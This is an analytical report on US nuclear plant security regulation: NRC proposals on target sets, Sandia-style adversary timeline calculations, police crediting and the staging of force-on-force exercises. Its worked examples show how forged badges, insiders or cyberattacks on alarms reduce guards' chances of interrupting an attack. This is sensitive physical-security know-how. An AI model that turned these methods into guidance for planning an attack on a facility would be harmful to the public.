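The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) criticized the proposal as soon as the NRC released it. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the group said that security forces would no longer have to prevent attacks that released more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Lyman said in September that terrorists could cause a meltdown as severe as Three Mile Island's and that the NRC would not consider it radiological sabotage, because the projected doses would be within the limits.

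About half of the core melted at Three Mile Island, far beyond the threshold for significant core damage. But the containment held in most of the radioactive material, and the NRC estimates that the highest dose at the site boundary was below 0.1 rem. An attack could cause a dose more than 200 times as large and still stay under 25 rem.

The NRC says existing reactors would comply with the new objective by continuing to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage. But the proposed regulation would no longer require them to prevent core damage, and existing licensees could adopt the alternatives if their analysis supported them. The NRC expects the alternatives to suit mainly reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water and that have security built into their design. It may well be right, because an operating plant would have trouble proving that its containment would perform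 as well under attack as Three Mile Island's did in an accident. Attackers with explosives and inside help might open a path through the containment as well as stop the cooling, and the analysis would have to include that possibility.

The two sides also disagree about the motive for the proposal. Lyman said in the UCS statement that the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money". The NRC estimates that the proposal would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That total covers the whole package, including changes to drug testing and guard training, so it does not show how much licensees would save by using achievable target sets. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defended the rule as "focusing on credible risks, enabling innovation and eliminating unnecessary burden without compromising security".

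For a new reactor design with little radioactive material, the NRC has the better case, since it would be wasteful to guard equipment whose loss could not seriously harm anyone off site. Lyman's objection is stronger for a large reactor of the present type. Treating core damage as the defenders' failure there leaves a safety margin, because the containment may still protect the public if they fail to prevent it. A licensee that relied on the containment to show that a target set was not achievable would no longer have that margin in an attack.

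Much would then depend on who checks the analysis. The NRC would review a new applicant's measures before approving its security plan, but would verify changes at existing plants through inspection. Exercises would probably be no better at exposing a target set that was wrongly excluded than one that the licensee overlooked.

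## How attack and response are timed

A licensee must stop attackers before they destroy the last element of any target set. To judge whether the guards can do so, analysts draw up an *adversary timeline*, which lists in order the tasks attackers must complete and how long each takes. They compare it with the time the guards need to respond.

Much of the standard method comes from Sandia National Laboratories. Bennett's *EASI* (1977) described a calculation, Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, that was simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* still includes it as an appendix, *EASI Model*. Sandia's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), material for an international training course, explains the reasoning more fully.

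### What each side has to do

In one of the course's examples, saboteurs want to destroy a pump. They need 6 seconds to get through a fence, 84 for an outer door, 120 for a wall, 84 for an inner door and 20 to destroy the pump, a little over five minutes in all. Sensors on the fence and doors can detect them along the way, and people nearby may hear them breaking through the wall.

A site detects an intruder only if a sensor reacts, its signal reaches the alarm station, and the person on duty there recognizes the alarm as real. The probability of detection is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If each step works nine times in ten, the site detects an intruder about 73 percent of the time.

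Response time runs from the alarm until enough guards are in position. Staff must assess the alarm and alert the guards, who then collect their weapons, travel to the scene and deploy. Guards posted one minute's run from a pump may therefore take well over a minute to respond. Sandia National Laboratories advises analysts to use a time the guards can meet reliably, which is normally longer than their average.

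*Interruption* happens when responders get into position in time to stop the attackers from finishing. NRC documents use the word "interdict" for this. *Neutralization* means ending the attackers' ability to continue, by killing them, capturing them or driving them off. A successful defense needs both, because responders can arrive in time and still lose the fight.

For a target set with several elements, the timeline runs until the attackers have destroyed the last one. In the invented plant, a single team that attacks the water supply, W, and then the backup, O, needs the time for both tasks plus the travel time between them. Two teams working at once need only the time the slower team takes. But the guards can then concentrate on stopping one team, because the attackers must destroy both W and O.

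### Why delay before detection is worth nothing

A locked door slows attackers down, but this helps the guards only if they are already responding. If attackers spend ten minutes cutting through an unwatched wall, the guards gain no time to respond. Delay before detection therefore has no value, apart from a possible deterrent effect that the Sandia method does not model. Detection is also useless if it comes when the attackers are seconds from finishing.

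The *critical detection point* is the last point at which detection still leaves the guards enough time to respond. To find it, an analyst adds up the attackers' task times backward from the end of the attack until the total exceeds the response time. A training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) does this for a theft at a site where guards take 100 seconds to respond. On their way out, the thieves need 60 seconds to free the material from its tie-downs, 10 to leave through an emergency exit, 30 to reach the fence and 10 to climb it. These tasks take 110 seconds in total, so someone must detect the thieves by the time they start on the tie-downs.

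The *probability of interruption*, P<sub>I</sub>, is the chance that at least one detector up to and including the critical detection point catches the attackers:

P<sub>I</sub> = 1 − (1 − P<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − P<sub>k</sub>)

P<sub>1</sub> to P<sub>k</sub> are the detection probabilities of the detectors that come early enough. Each bracket is the chance that one of these detectors misses the attackers, so the product is the chance that all of them miss.

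Suppose that attackers heading for a pump must pass three sensors. The table shows which of them give the guards enough warning.

| Sensor | Probability of detection | Attacker work left | In time for a 150-second response? | In time for a 100-second response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.9 | 300 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Outer door | 0.8 | 120 seconds | No | Yes |
| Pump room | 0.95 | 30 seconds | No | No |

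If the guards need 150 seconds, only the fence sensor gives them enough warning, and the probability of interruption is 0.9. If they need 100 seconds, the outer door sensor does too, and the probability rises to 1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98. The pump room has the best sensor, but it doesn't raise the probability in either case. With the slower response, the site would detect 99.9 percent of attacks at some point, but the guards would arrive too late in about one attack in ten.

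Suppose that the licensee installs a barrier that takes a minute to break through. Placing it outside the fence does not change the probability of interruption. If it is between the outer door and the pump room, attackers who trip the outer-door sensor have 180 seconds of work left instead of 120. Guards who take 150 seconds to respond to that alarm can then arrive in time, which raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.98. Cutting the guards' response time by 50 seconds would have the same effect.

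The pump example from the Sandia course is just as sensitive to small changes. With a 120-second response, only detection at the fence (probability 0.1) or the outer door (0.6) comes early enough for responders to interrupt the attack, so the probability of interruption is 0.64. Adding 30 seconds to the time needed to destroy the pump would raise it to about 0.89, because detection at the wall would then leave responders 134 seconds instead of 104. The course combines this change with a faster response and a better door sensor to reach 0.9973, though according to the course a site would probably not need all three.

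The point during a task when the alarm goes off also matters. In another example from the course, attackers take five minutes to force the door of a vital area and one more to sabotage the target, while the guards need four minutes to respond. A sensor that reacts only when the door gives way leaves the guards one minute, which is too little. Only a sensor on an earlier door gives enough warning, so the probability of interruption is 0.6. The course raises it to 0.96 by putting sensors on the fence. A vital-area sensor that reacted at the start of the break-in would do equally well here, because it would leave the guards six minutes.

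### From interruption to effectiveness

The *probability of neutralization*, P<sub>N</sub>, is the chance that the guards defeat the attackers once they have interrupted them. Multiplying it by the probability of interruption gives the effectiveness of the defense, P<sub>E</sub>:

P<sub>E</sub> = P<sub>I</sub> × P<sub>N</sub>

If P<sub>N</sub> is 0.85 in the three-sensor case, effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 with the 150-second response and 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833 with the 100-second response. Better sensors or barriers could not raise effectiveness above 0.85 unless the guards also became more likely to win the fight.

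These figures describe one path to one target, and a typical facility has hundreds of paths. Analysts map them on an *adversary sequence diagram*, which shows the layers of protection around a target and the ways through each layer. They use the effectiveness of the weakest path as the figure for the whole site, because attackers may find that path. The NRC's public regulations set no minimum for any of these probabilities.

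Detection probabilities come from performance tests, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2015). Analysts estimate neutralization from expert judgment, computer simulations and force-on-force exercises. But one exercise is a small sample. A plant with an effectiveness of 0.765 would win about three exercises in four, so a single win could not distinguish it from a plant with an effectiveness of 0.833.

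The 2007 course calls its own shortcut for estimating effectiveness "now-discredited". The shortcut multiplied a path's probability of interruption by a probability of neutralization from a crude computer model, based mainly on numbers of fighters, weapons and arrival times. By then, US analysts instead worked out a detailed scenario for the path and used simulations to estimate effectiveness.

Multiplying the two probabilities is sound if both describe the same attack, but a single figure for neutralization can hide the difference between early and late alarms. With a 100-second response, guards have 200 seconds to spare after a fence alarm and only 20 after an outer-door alarm. Suppose they win 85 percent of the fights after a fence alarm but only half of those after an outer-door alarm. The fence sensor gives the first warning in 90 percent of attacks and the outer door in 8 percent, so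 effectiveness is (0.9 × 0.85) + (0.08 × 0.5) = 0.805, compared with 0.833 if the 85 percent figure is used for both alarms.

### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 0.98 assumes that the sensors fail independently, meaning that a miss at the fence does not make a miss at the outer door more likely. If whatever defeats the fence sensor always defeats the door sensor too, the door sensor adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.9. This could happen if, for example, the two alarms share a cable or the same tired operator dismisses both. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) warned that hackers might disable a sensor before a physical attack, a combination that earlier assessment methods did not model. An intruder who silenced the whole alarm station could reduce the probability of interruption to almost zero.

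The calculation also treats the task times as known. Guards who take 100 seconds to respond to an outer-door alarm arrive with only 20 seconds to spare. If attackers bring a better tool and finish in 95 seconds, that alarm comes too late and the probability of interruption drops back to 0.9.

EASI accounts for this uncertainty by assuming that delay and response times each follow a bell curve. Suppose the time left after the outer door averages 120 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, and the response time averages 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 15. The guards would then arrive in time after about 79 percent of outer-door alarms, and the overall probability of interruption would be about 0.96. EASI also includes the chance that a message fails to reach the guards.

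The bell curve is an assumption, because analysts seldom have enough data to know how task times vary. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes work on a statistical basis for these timelines. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) uses random sampling to analyze many paths and lets the critical detection point move. These methods can show how fragile a result is, but they still depend on realistic data about how long attackers take.

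Attackers' tactics can also change the times and probabilities. An explosive may open a door in seconds but reveal the attack, while picking the lock is slow and quiet. An attacker with a forged badge may pass a checkpoint without raising an alarm. If such a deception cuts the chance of detection at the fence from 0.9 to 0.3, a site with a 150-second response has a probability of interruption of only 0.3.

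In the usual model, attackers avoid detection until the critical detection point and then hurry, because an alarm after that point comes too late for guards to stop them. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach*, a Texas A&M University study, tested several strategies at one facility and found that attackers were least likely to be interrupted if they rushed from the start, because the facility's protection was unbalanced. The study concluded that analysis based on the critical detection point may not suit every facility.

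An insider at the plant can weaken detection, delay and response in the same attack, for example by disabling a sensor, leaving a door unlocked and sending the guards to the wrong building. An insider acting alone may have permission to be next to the pump, so the fence and doors would neither detect nor delay them. Sandia National Laboratories therefore analyzes lone insiders separately. When an insider helps an outside team, Sandia changes the detection, delay and response figures for the attack.

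### The clock from equipment loss to core damage

Guards who fail to save a target set have lost the race on the adversary timeline, but the core takes time to overheat. Operators may be able to restore cooling in that time, perhaps with the portable pumps and generators that US plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident, known as FLEX equipment. As in the proposed test for achievable target sets, they must wait until the attackers can no longer interfere. Measured from the start of the attack, the condition is:

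end of interference + time for operator action < loss of equipment + time from loss to core damage

Suppose attackers destroy the last element 10 minutes into the attack, and core damage would follow three hours later. If operators need one hour to restore cooling by another route, they must be able to start by 2 hours 10 minutes into the attack.

The time to core damage depends on the plant and the scenario, for instance on which equipment survives and how much heat the fuel gives off. A licensee that wants to rely on this time must also decide how long to assume the attackers can keep operators away, which was a central question in the NRC's work on outside help.

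### How long a site must hold out

In July 2020 the NRC staff sent the Commission SECY-20-0070, a paper that is public only in redacted form. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-20-0070* (Hanson, 2020) describes its main idea, a "reasonable assurance of protection time" of eight hours, during which a licensee should be able to defend against the DBT independently. The staff based the figure on the protection that existing rules provide, the decline in the attackers' capability over time, and the additional resources the staff expected to reach the site after eight hours.

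Under the staff's plan, a licensee could justify a shorter, site-specific *security bounding time* by showing that police, or off-duty guards called back to the plant, would control the attack sooner. The nuclear industry had proposed this concept in January 2019. The NRC would use the protection time and calculations of the time to core damage to decide how target set elements figured in a plant's defenses.

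The assumed start time can decide whether an operator action is useful. If operators cannot start until hour 8, a one-hour action finishes at hour 9. That would be soon enough if core damage came at hour 10, but in the example above it comes at 3 hours 10 minutes. With a bounding time of two hours, the action would finish at hour 3, ten minutes before core damage. *Crediting Law Enforcement Response* (Sullivan and Helton, 2020) explains that a licensee could then add operator actions and FLEX equipment to its target sets and perhaps revise its protective strategy. Attackers would have more elements to defeat, so the guards might be able to give up some positions without losing the whole target set.

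The NRC has defined the bounding time in two ways. Sullivan and Helton (2020), who worked for the agency, measured it from the recognition of an attack until operators could begin their work. NRC's *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025) measures it from the start of the attack until operators have completed any planned actions. In the example, a bounding time of two hours under the 2020 definition becomes three hours under the 2025 one, even if someone recognizes the attack immediately. If attackers spend half an hour on the site unnoticed, the difference grows by half an hour.

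### May a licensee count on the police?

Plants have agreements with local police, but their security plans have not treated police help as essential for defeating the DBT attackers. In October 2018 the Commission asked its staff for ways to credit that help. Doane (2019), the NRC's executive director for operations, recommended new approaches in *Crediting Options for Operator Actions and Law Enforcement Response*, and SECY-20-0070 followed a year later. The staff believed that earlier rulemakings required licensees to defend themselves without outside help, so the NRC would have to reinterpret its regulations to credit police help.

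Svinicki (2020), in *Chairman Svinicki Comments on SECY-20-0070*, argued that there was nothing to reinterpret. The staff had relied on remarks the Commission made in reply to public comments, and the regulations themselves told licensees to document police assistance in their plans. The Commission had also expressly rejected the view that a plant's own personnel must defeat the DBT without additional responders. The argument is strong on the wording of the rules, but Hanson had a good practical reason for a formal notice. Counting on police would be a major departure from past practice, and the public should have a chance to comment.

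The commissioners also disagreed about how much the NRC should check in advance. Hanson wanted licensees to apply for a license amendment, because the agency might need to review police capabilities and the calculations of time to core damage. Wright preferred the existing process for changing security plans, which requires prior approval only if a change would make the plan less effective (*Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-20-0070*, 2021).

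The Commission approved the reinterpretation in June 2024, and the NRC published a proposed version on 17 January 2025. The proposed version followed Wright's preference on approval. A licensee could adopt a bounding time if it concluded that doing so did not reduce effectiveness, and report the change within two months. The proposal does not appear to have become final. An index of the docket, frtracker.app's *2 Federal Register documents in this docket*, lists only the proposal and a correction published two weeks later.

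The main weakness of the proposal is that neither the NRC nor a licensee can compel police to maintain the abilities they promise. The NRC answers that it is confident police will honor their commitments, and that licensees would have to develop detailed response plans with them. It would not require police to meet the training standards that apply to a plant's guards. Police will very probably come when a nuclear plant is under attack, but that alone is poor evidence of when enough of them would arrive, or whether they could defeat trained attackers with automatic weapons and explosives.

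The June 2026 proposal would go further by letting off-site responders replace some or all of a plant's own armed responders. A licensee that relied entirely on off-site responders would need prior Commission approval. A licensee that kept some of its own armed responders would apparently not need approval under this provision, although the general rule on changes that weaken a security plan would still apply.

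On this timeline, it would be hard for many sites to rely on police alone. If police needed 20 minutes to arrive and deploy, the probability of interruption in the three-sensor case would be zero, because the attackers need only five minutes after the fence alarm. The licensee would have to add barriers that delayed the attackers by at least another 15 minutes after detection, or have a reactor that could go without the lost equipment until police had retaken the site and operators had finished their work. Some new reactor designs may allow that much time.

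## How the mock attack is staged and who controls it

Timeline calculations depend on assumptions about sensors, travel times and gunfights. An exercise replaces some of these assumptions by having real guards cross a real site, but the people who stage it still have to make choices, any of which can decide the result. They pick the attackers' plan, set how long a simulated break-in takes and rule on which equipment the attackers have destroyed.

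### From planning week to the attack

Through 2025, an NRC inspection took two weeks on site, separated by a two-week gap, according to the NRC's background paper of February 2026. In the first week, inspectors toured the site, held tabletop drills and wrote scenarios with their Special Operations advisers. The drills also covered what police and emergency officials would do.

The mock adversary force expanded each scenario into a "mission narrative", a detailed plan of attack. Once the inspectors had approved the narrative, they gave it to the licensee, which used the time before the exercise to prepare "event and controller matrices". These are apparently the script for the controllers, who act as the exercise's referees. The licensee also worked out how to simulate anything that could not be done for real, while the mock adversary force rehearsed. After outside feedback, the NRC planned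 to lengthen this preparation period to three weeks, starting in 2027.

Licensees could also use the gap to challenge any part of a scenario they thought was unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat (DBT). The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, has guidance on settling these disputes. In May 2025 it asked the NRC to review a revised version free of charge, according to the NRC's *Response to the Nuclear Energy Institute's Request for a Fee Exemption*.

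The mock attack took place in the second week. Afterwards the licensee reviewed its own performance, and inspectors checked that it had recorded its mistakes for correction.

Even when the NRC ran the test, the licensee received the attack plan in advance and wrote the referees' script. The result depended partly on the licensee's planners keeping the plan secret from its guards.

### How a controller decides that equipment is lost

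Laser gear can register a hit on a person, but it cannot show whether an explosive would have wrecked a pump, so someone has to judge that. The NRC's manual chapter on exercise results calls a lost component "simulated destroyed or compromised" but contains no test for when a component reaches that state. Controllers presumably check whether the attackers reached the equipment with the right tools and stayed as long as the script requires.

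The required time matters because the margins are small. In the earlier example with three sensors, even the faster guards have only 20 seconds to spare after an outer-door alarm. They would lose if a controller declared the pump destroyed after five seconds of work in the pump room instead of the required 30.

The loss of an operator action is harder to judge than the loss of a pump. An action can't be physically destroyed, so a controller has to decide whether the attackers would have kept a crew from completing it. For the hand-connected backup in the invented plant, the controller might have to guess whether the crew would have gone out under fire to connect it.

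Controllers can also make mistakes, and the NRC's manual lists controller failures among the anomalies that can make the outcome of an exercise impossible to determine. This protects against bad rulings that inspectors notice, but they could easily miss a controller who consistently gives one side a few extra seconds.

### Warning, pauses and good weather

The NRC tells the guards in advance which week the mock attack will come, for safety and logistical reasons and so that the licensee can organize two sets of guards, according to an NRC backgrounder. Guards who expect an attack are probably quicker to believe an alarm, so an exercise is weak evidence of how fast they would react to an unannounced attack on an ordinary night, when most alarms turn out to be nothing.

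Advance planning also creates opportunities for leaks. During one safety walk-through, a site employee made motions that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, thought the guards might have performed better as a result. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, quoted GAO's findings in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*. GAO had released its report on plant security, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), that April.

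Time-outs and simulations can also skew performance, as King acknowledged in the staff's February 2026 proposals. A pause may give guards time to work out where the attackers are heading, or give the attackers time to recover from a surprise. Either could change the outcome of an exercise decided by seconds.

Safety limits realism in other ways. Participants fire blanks at one another on an industrial site where a second guard force carries live weapons, and they cannot blow holes in the walls. Laser gear, which GAO had recommended in 2003 to get an accurate count of shots fired, settles disputes about who shot whom. But a bush or thin partition blocks a laser beam and not a rifle bullet, so cover that works in an exercise might not work in an attack.

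Two exercises in 2025 were canceled because of bad weather, according to the NRC's report to Congress. Canceling a drill in such weather is sensible, but real attackers might prefer those conditions.

The warning and the weather probably favor the guards, while pauses and controllers' rulings could favor either side. Despite these distortions, inspectors who watched guards move under simulated fire could tell licensees how to reduce the risk of their guards shooting one another.

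### How the scenario sets the difficulty

The DBT is an upper limit on what the attackers may bring, and a scenario can be much easier than that limit. The scenario's writers choose the target set, the route, the number of entry points and the tactics. The DBT allows for deception. In the three-sensor example with the slower response, attackers who used a forged badge at the fence would cut the chance of success for the same guards at the same site from about 77 percent to about 26 percent.

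The NRC staff plan to limit how hard a scenario can be. Under the scoring system that King described, each scenario would have a maximum score, which would restrict how many attributes of the DBT it could combine. The system is modeled on the Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix of the Department of Energy (DOE), which tests security at its own nuclear sites. A working group of officials from the NRC, DOE and the Defense Department recommended a version adapted to the NRC's DBT.

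DOE also chooses scenarios differently. The site's own vulnerability analysts write a catalog of scenarios, a federal security official approves it, and DOE's assessors pick one from it. According to the NRC's background paper, this process is not a precise fit for the NRC because DOE tests government facilities.

Suppose a scoring system gives one point each to an active insider, a vehicle bomb, a second entry point, an incapacitating agent and a cyberattack, and caps each exercise at two points. These features form ten possible pairs, so a plant with one exercise every three years would need 30 years to face each pair once. It would never face three of the features together.

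King defends the cap by arguing that scenarios should be challenging but reasonable for a private security force, and should concentrate on the attributes that intelligence suggests are most probable. Simpler scenarios also need fewer simulations, which should make them more realistic. A common scale could also make exercises at different plants easier to compare.

The DBT already defines what a private security force must be able to defend against. King warned that the cap could create a "perception" that exercises do not test the full DBT, and that perception would be correct if the cap rules out combinations that the DBT includes. Earlier scenarios probably did not combine every attribute either, but inspectors could choose a harder combination if they thought a plant was vulnerable to it.

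The industry, through NEI, is writing the scoring method, and the NRC staff will evaluate it before using it. NEI planned to submit a draft in February 2026. The NRC was still discussing a "planned submittal" with NEI at closed meetings on 24 March and 22 April, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) and its notice *Pre-submittal Meeting for NEI Scoring Methodology* (2026).

The staff also plan to stop live tests of some tactics that are hard to simulate. King's example is the "unattended opening", a narrow passage through a security boundary, such as a duct or drain. Simulated crawls through these openings have been unrealistic, given the two sides unfair chances to engage each other, and produced exercises with no clear result. Inspectors would assess the openings during other inspections instead.

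This is reasonable if the question is whether a person can fit through a drain or whether its sensor works, since an inspector can check that without a mock attack. But an inspection would reveal much less about how guards would respond to attackers who came out of the drain behind their positions.

### Who supplies the attackers

Before September 2001, plant operators put together their own mock attack teams, often from guards at the same site, guards from other companies and members of state police tactical teams. An older NRC backgrounder describes the results as inconsistent. The redesigned program needed a permanent, trained team, and between May and December 2003 NRC staff looked for ways to create one.

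NEI hired Wackenhut, a security company, to supply and manage the attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so it was often testing its own employees. POGO wrote to the NRC's chairman that it had expected the agency to develop its own teams, and called the arrangement a "blatant conflict of interest". After members of Congress and the public raised similar concerns, the NRC's inspector general conducted a special inquiry into whether the agency had adequate controls.

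Wackenhut had an obvious reason to want its guards to win. If the attackers held back slightly, it would be hard to detect, because slow movement or a poor choice of cover can look like ordinary error. But a conflict of interest is not evidence that they held back. The one lapse that Brian quoted from GAO involved a site employee, not the attackers.

The NRC responded to such concerns by requiring a clear division between the attackers and the plant's guards, and by setting standards for the attackers' fitness, weapons skills and tactics. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight of Mock Adversary Force*, a January 2024 letter from the NRC to NEI, explains that the standards are meant to ensure that the team trains in attack rather than defense. An inspector was to attend the team's requalification training that February, at NEI's expense.

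The industry still manages the attackers. In early 2026 the NRC used two teams, one administered by NEI and the other by the plant owners Entergy and NextEra. Since 2019 the Commission has allowed licensees to set up more teams if the NRC staff approve them. NRC inspectors and Special Operations advisers oversee the teams.

The NRC counts these supervised teams as the first of three safeguards against conflicts of interest. It also provides standard laser gear and blank-firing weapons, maintained to a DOE standard. It has written the scenarios with little involvement from the licensee. Because the industry managed the attackers, much of the test's independence came from the NRC's control of the scenario.

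### What the Commission changed in 2026

In 2014 the NRC cut the number of exercises it runs from three to two and began inspecting licensee-run exercises to compensate. It cut the number to one in January 2026. The next month, the staff proposed returning to two NRC-run exercises in one visit and ending the separate observation of licensee-run exercises. The Commission chose a different combination, according to a memorandum by its secretary, Safford.

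| | In force from January 2026 | Staff proposal, February 2026 | Commission decision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-run exercises per three-year cycle | One | Two | One |
| NRC observation of a licensee-run exercise | Yes | No | Yes, but done more efficiently |
| Who writes the scenario for an NRC-run exercise | The NRC | The licensee if it wishes, with NRC approval | As the staff proposed |
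| After the 2026–2028 cycle | No change planned | No change proposed | One licensee-run exercise, observed by the NRC |

The staff had argued for two exercises because one may end quickly, test only a single line of attack and leave most of the guards with little to do. A time-out or a bad simulation also affects the result more when there is no second exercise. The Commission rejected the second exercise, and the memorandum includes neither its reasons nor the individual votes. The NRC released the voting record separately on 3 April as *VR-SECY-26-0015* (2026).

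Under the new arrangement for writing scenarios, the NRC selects the target sets, the lines of attack and the DBT attributes to test. A licensee that chooses to take part then writes the scenario, the mission narrative and the controllers' script, and the NRC reviews them. King expected most or all licensees to take part. The staff also proposed dropping the labels for exercise outcomes, partly because the labels had led to disputes over scenarios.

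The Commission itself added the move to licensee-run exercises after 2028. Lyman stresses that the staff never offered it as an option, and King's paper supports this. According to King, the NRC's general counsel had no legal objection to the staff's proposals, but the package counsel reviewed did not include this change.

In July 2025, NEI recommended that the NRC stop running exercises at operating plants and let licensees lead them. In September it repeated the request and offered a fallback in which the NRC would set the main features of a scenario and approve the finished version, while the licensee wrote the details. The NRC staff proposed something close to the fallback. The Commission adopted the staff's proposal for the current cycle and NEI's original request for the period after it.

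### The dispute over licensee-run exercises

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in an interview with the American Nuclear Society's magazine. He said that licensees "know their facilities better than we do", so their involvement would make scenarios more realistic. He also said that the NRC would keep some control, including choosing the target. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), a fact sheet, likewise says that the agency will keep its authority to review and approve scenarios. It also says that the revised security inspection program as a whole will need about half the resources it did before.

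King put the normal effort for a force-on-force inspection under the old procedure at 393 hours. The NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in effect since 1 July, estimates 60 hours a year for the new procedure, or 180 over three years. Much of the reduction is in planning, when inspectors used to look for weak points in the defenses.

In E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh also defended the wider security cuts by saying that the plants are some of the country's "most hardened" industrial facilities and probably not the most attractive targets. He may be right, but the exercises are one of the main ways to find out whether a plant's defenses work as well as they appear to.

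In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman predicted that the decision would lead to a "stage-managed event", like professional wrestling, in which plant managers and staff ran the whole exercise and the NRC could only watch. He argued that this would create conflicts of interest that violate the law Congress passed in 2005.

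The idea of industry-run exercises is older than that law. Lyman recounts that the industry proposed running the exercises itself, with the NRC as an observer, after plants did badly in the tests of the 1990s. David Orrik, who led those tests for the NRC, called the plan "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman writes that the agency was on course to adopt it anyway until the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular.

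Lyman's comparison with wrestling goes beyond the evidence, because the NRC has not yet decided how the new exercises will work. The Commission wants a plan by June 2028 that includes lessons from the current cycle, and it told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines. The procedure in use when the staff made their proposals required inspectors who observed a licensee's exercise to check that its scenarios were realistic and used credible tactics and target sets.

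Still, the NRC's account supports much of his concern. The NRC says in its background paper that none of the three safeguards against conflicts of interest applies when it observes a licensee's exercise. The Commission expects to move away from NRC-provided laser gear and attackers, and told the staff to look for unintended consequences. The staff had already found, in a study several years ago, that licensees' own laser gear varied too much in safety and capability for use in NRC-run exercises.

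A licensee that drafts the scenario poses a modest risk as long as the NRC chooses the target set and checks the draft. It would be much riskier to let the licensee choose the target set, even if everyone were honest. In the invented plant, guards who hold one train's pump and the other train's power supply leave one of the five target sets undefended. A licensee that trusted this plan could base its exercises on the other four, win every time and never discover the gap.

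## How an exercise is judged and what follows a failure

Once controllers have ruled on which elements the attackers destroyed, inspectors have to decide what the result means. Through 2025 they put each completed exercise into one of four classes, which the NRC defined in its report to Congress:

- **Effective:** the licensee carried out its protective strategy in line with approved plans and requirements.
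- **Marginal:** the guards prevented the loss of a complete target set, but the attackers simulated the loss of some of its elements before the guards neutralized them.
- **Ineffective:** the licensee did not carry out its strategy effectively in line with those plans and requirements.
- **Indeterminate:** something abnormal skewed the exercise so badly that inspectors could not determine the outcome.

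In the earlier version of the manual chapter, only the definition of the marginal class mentions the target set. The version that took effect on 1 January 2026 is clearer because it defines success and failure by what happens to the target set used in the exercise. An exercise is effective if the strategy protected that set from simulated destruction and compromise. It is ineffective if the strategy failed and the attackers simulated destroying or compromising every element of the set. The indeterminate class stayed much the same, but the marginal class, for which the NRC had added criteria in July 2012, was dropped. The NRC rewrote the whole chapter in September 2025 to reflect the cut from two NRC-run exercises to one, and the revision history includes no reason for dropping the class.

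### Four invented cases

Suppose an exercise at the invented plant is built around the target set {PA, PB, O}, which consists of the two pumps and the backup that operators connect by hand. The table shows how inspectors would probably judge four possible results.

| What happens | Through 2025 | Text effective 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the attackers before they touch any equipment | Effective | Effective |
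| Attackers destroy both pumps, and guards stop them before they reach the backup | Marginal | No class of its own, probably effective |
| Attackers destroy both pumps and the backup, and guards then kill every attacker | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Guards stop the attackers with tactics outside the site's plan | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Guards fail even if they kill every attacker, if the attackers have already finished the last task on the adversary timeline. By then the core has begun to heat up, and killing the attackers does not restart the pumps. Guards who suffer heavy losses can still succeed if they keep the attackers away from the backup.

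The definition also makes no allowance for repairs after the attack. The defenders lose the exercise when the attackers defeat the last element of a target set, even if operators might have hours to restore cooling by some other route. Planned actions that the licensee can take credit for should already be in the target set, so the attackers have to defeat those too.

An unplanned success is harder to classify. Suppose a guard leaves her assigned post on a hunch, runs into the attackers behind a warehouse and stops them. The plant is safe, but the planned defense was never used. A guard might not have the same hunch on another night, so calling the exercise effective would give the licensee credit for an untested strategy.

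This reasoning is sound if the purpose is to test the strategy, but less convincing if the purpose is to predict how the plant would do in a real attack, since real guards improvise too. Under this rule, improvising can also make a plant fail an exercise but may not be able to make it pass. If the guard's hunch had taken her away from the attackers and they had destroyed the whole target set, the result would fit the definition of ineffective.

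### Where the January 2026 text leaves gaps

Without a marginal class, inspectors have to put a partial loss in another class. It cannot be "ineffective", because that requires the loss of every element in the target set. "Effective" fits best, since a target set is a combination of elements and is not lost as long as one of them survives. Inspectors could then rate any mistakes by the guards separately, under the general process for security findings. But a plant that lost nothing would get the same rating as a plant that was one element away from core damage.

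There is still a reasonable case for dropping the marginal class, because a licensee may deliberately leave some equipment undefended to protect something else. If the guards at the invented plant planned to give up both pumps and hold the backup, losing the pumps would be part of a successful defense, but the result would have been marginal under the old definition. The number of elements lost is a poor measure of how close the guards came to failing unless inspectors also consider which elements they were trying to hold.

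Another gap comes from judging the exercise by the *selected* target set. Suppose guards drive the attackers out of the pump hall after they have destroyed only PA. A second team of attackers then destroys power supply EB and the backup (O). The attackers have now completed {PA, EB, O}, which is also a target set, and in a real attack the core would be damaged. But because PB survived, the attackers did not destroy the selected set under the literal definition.

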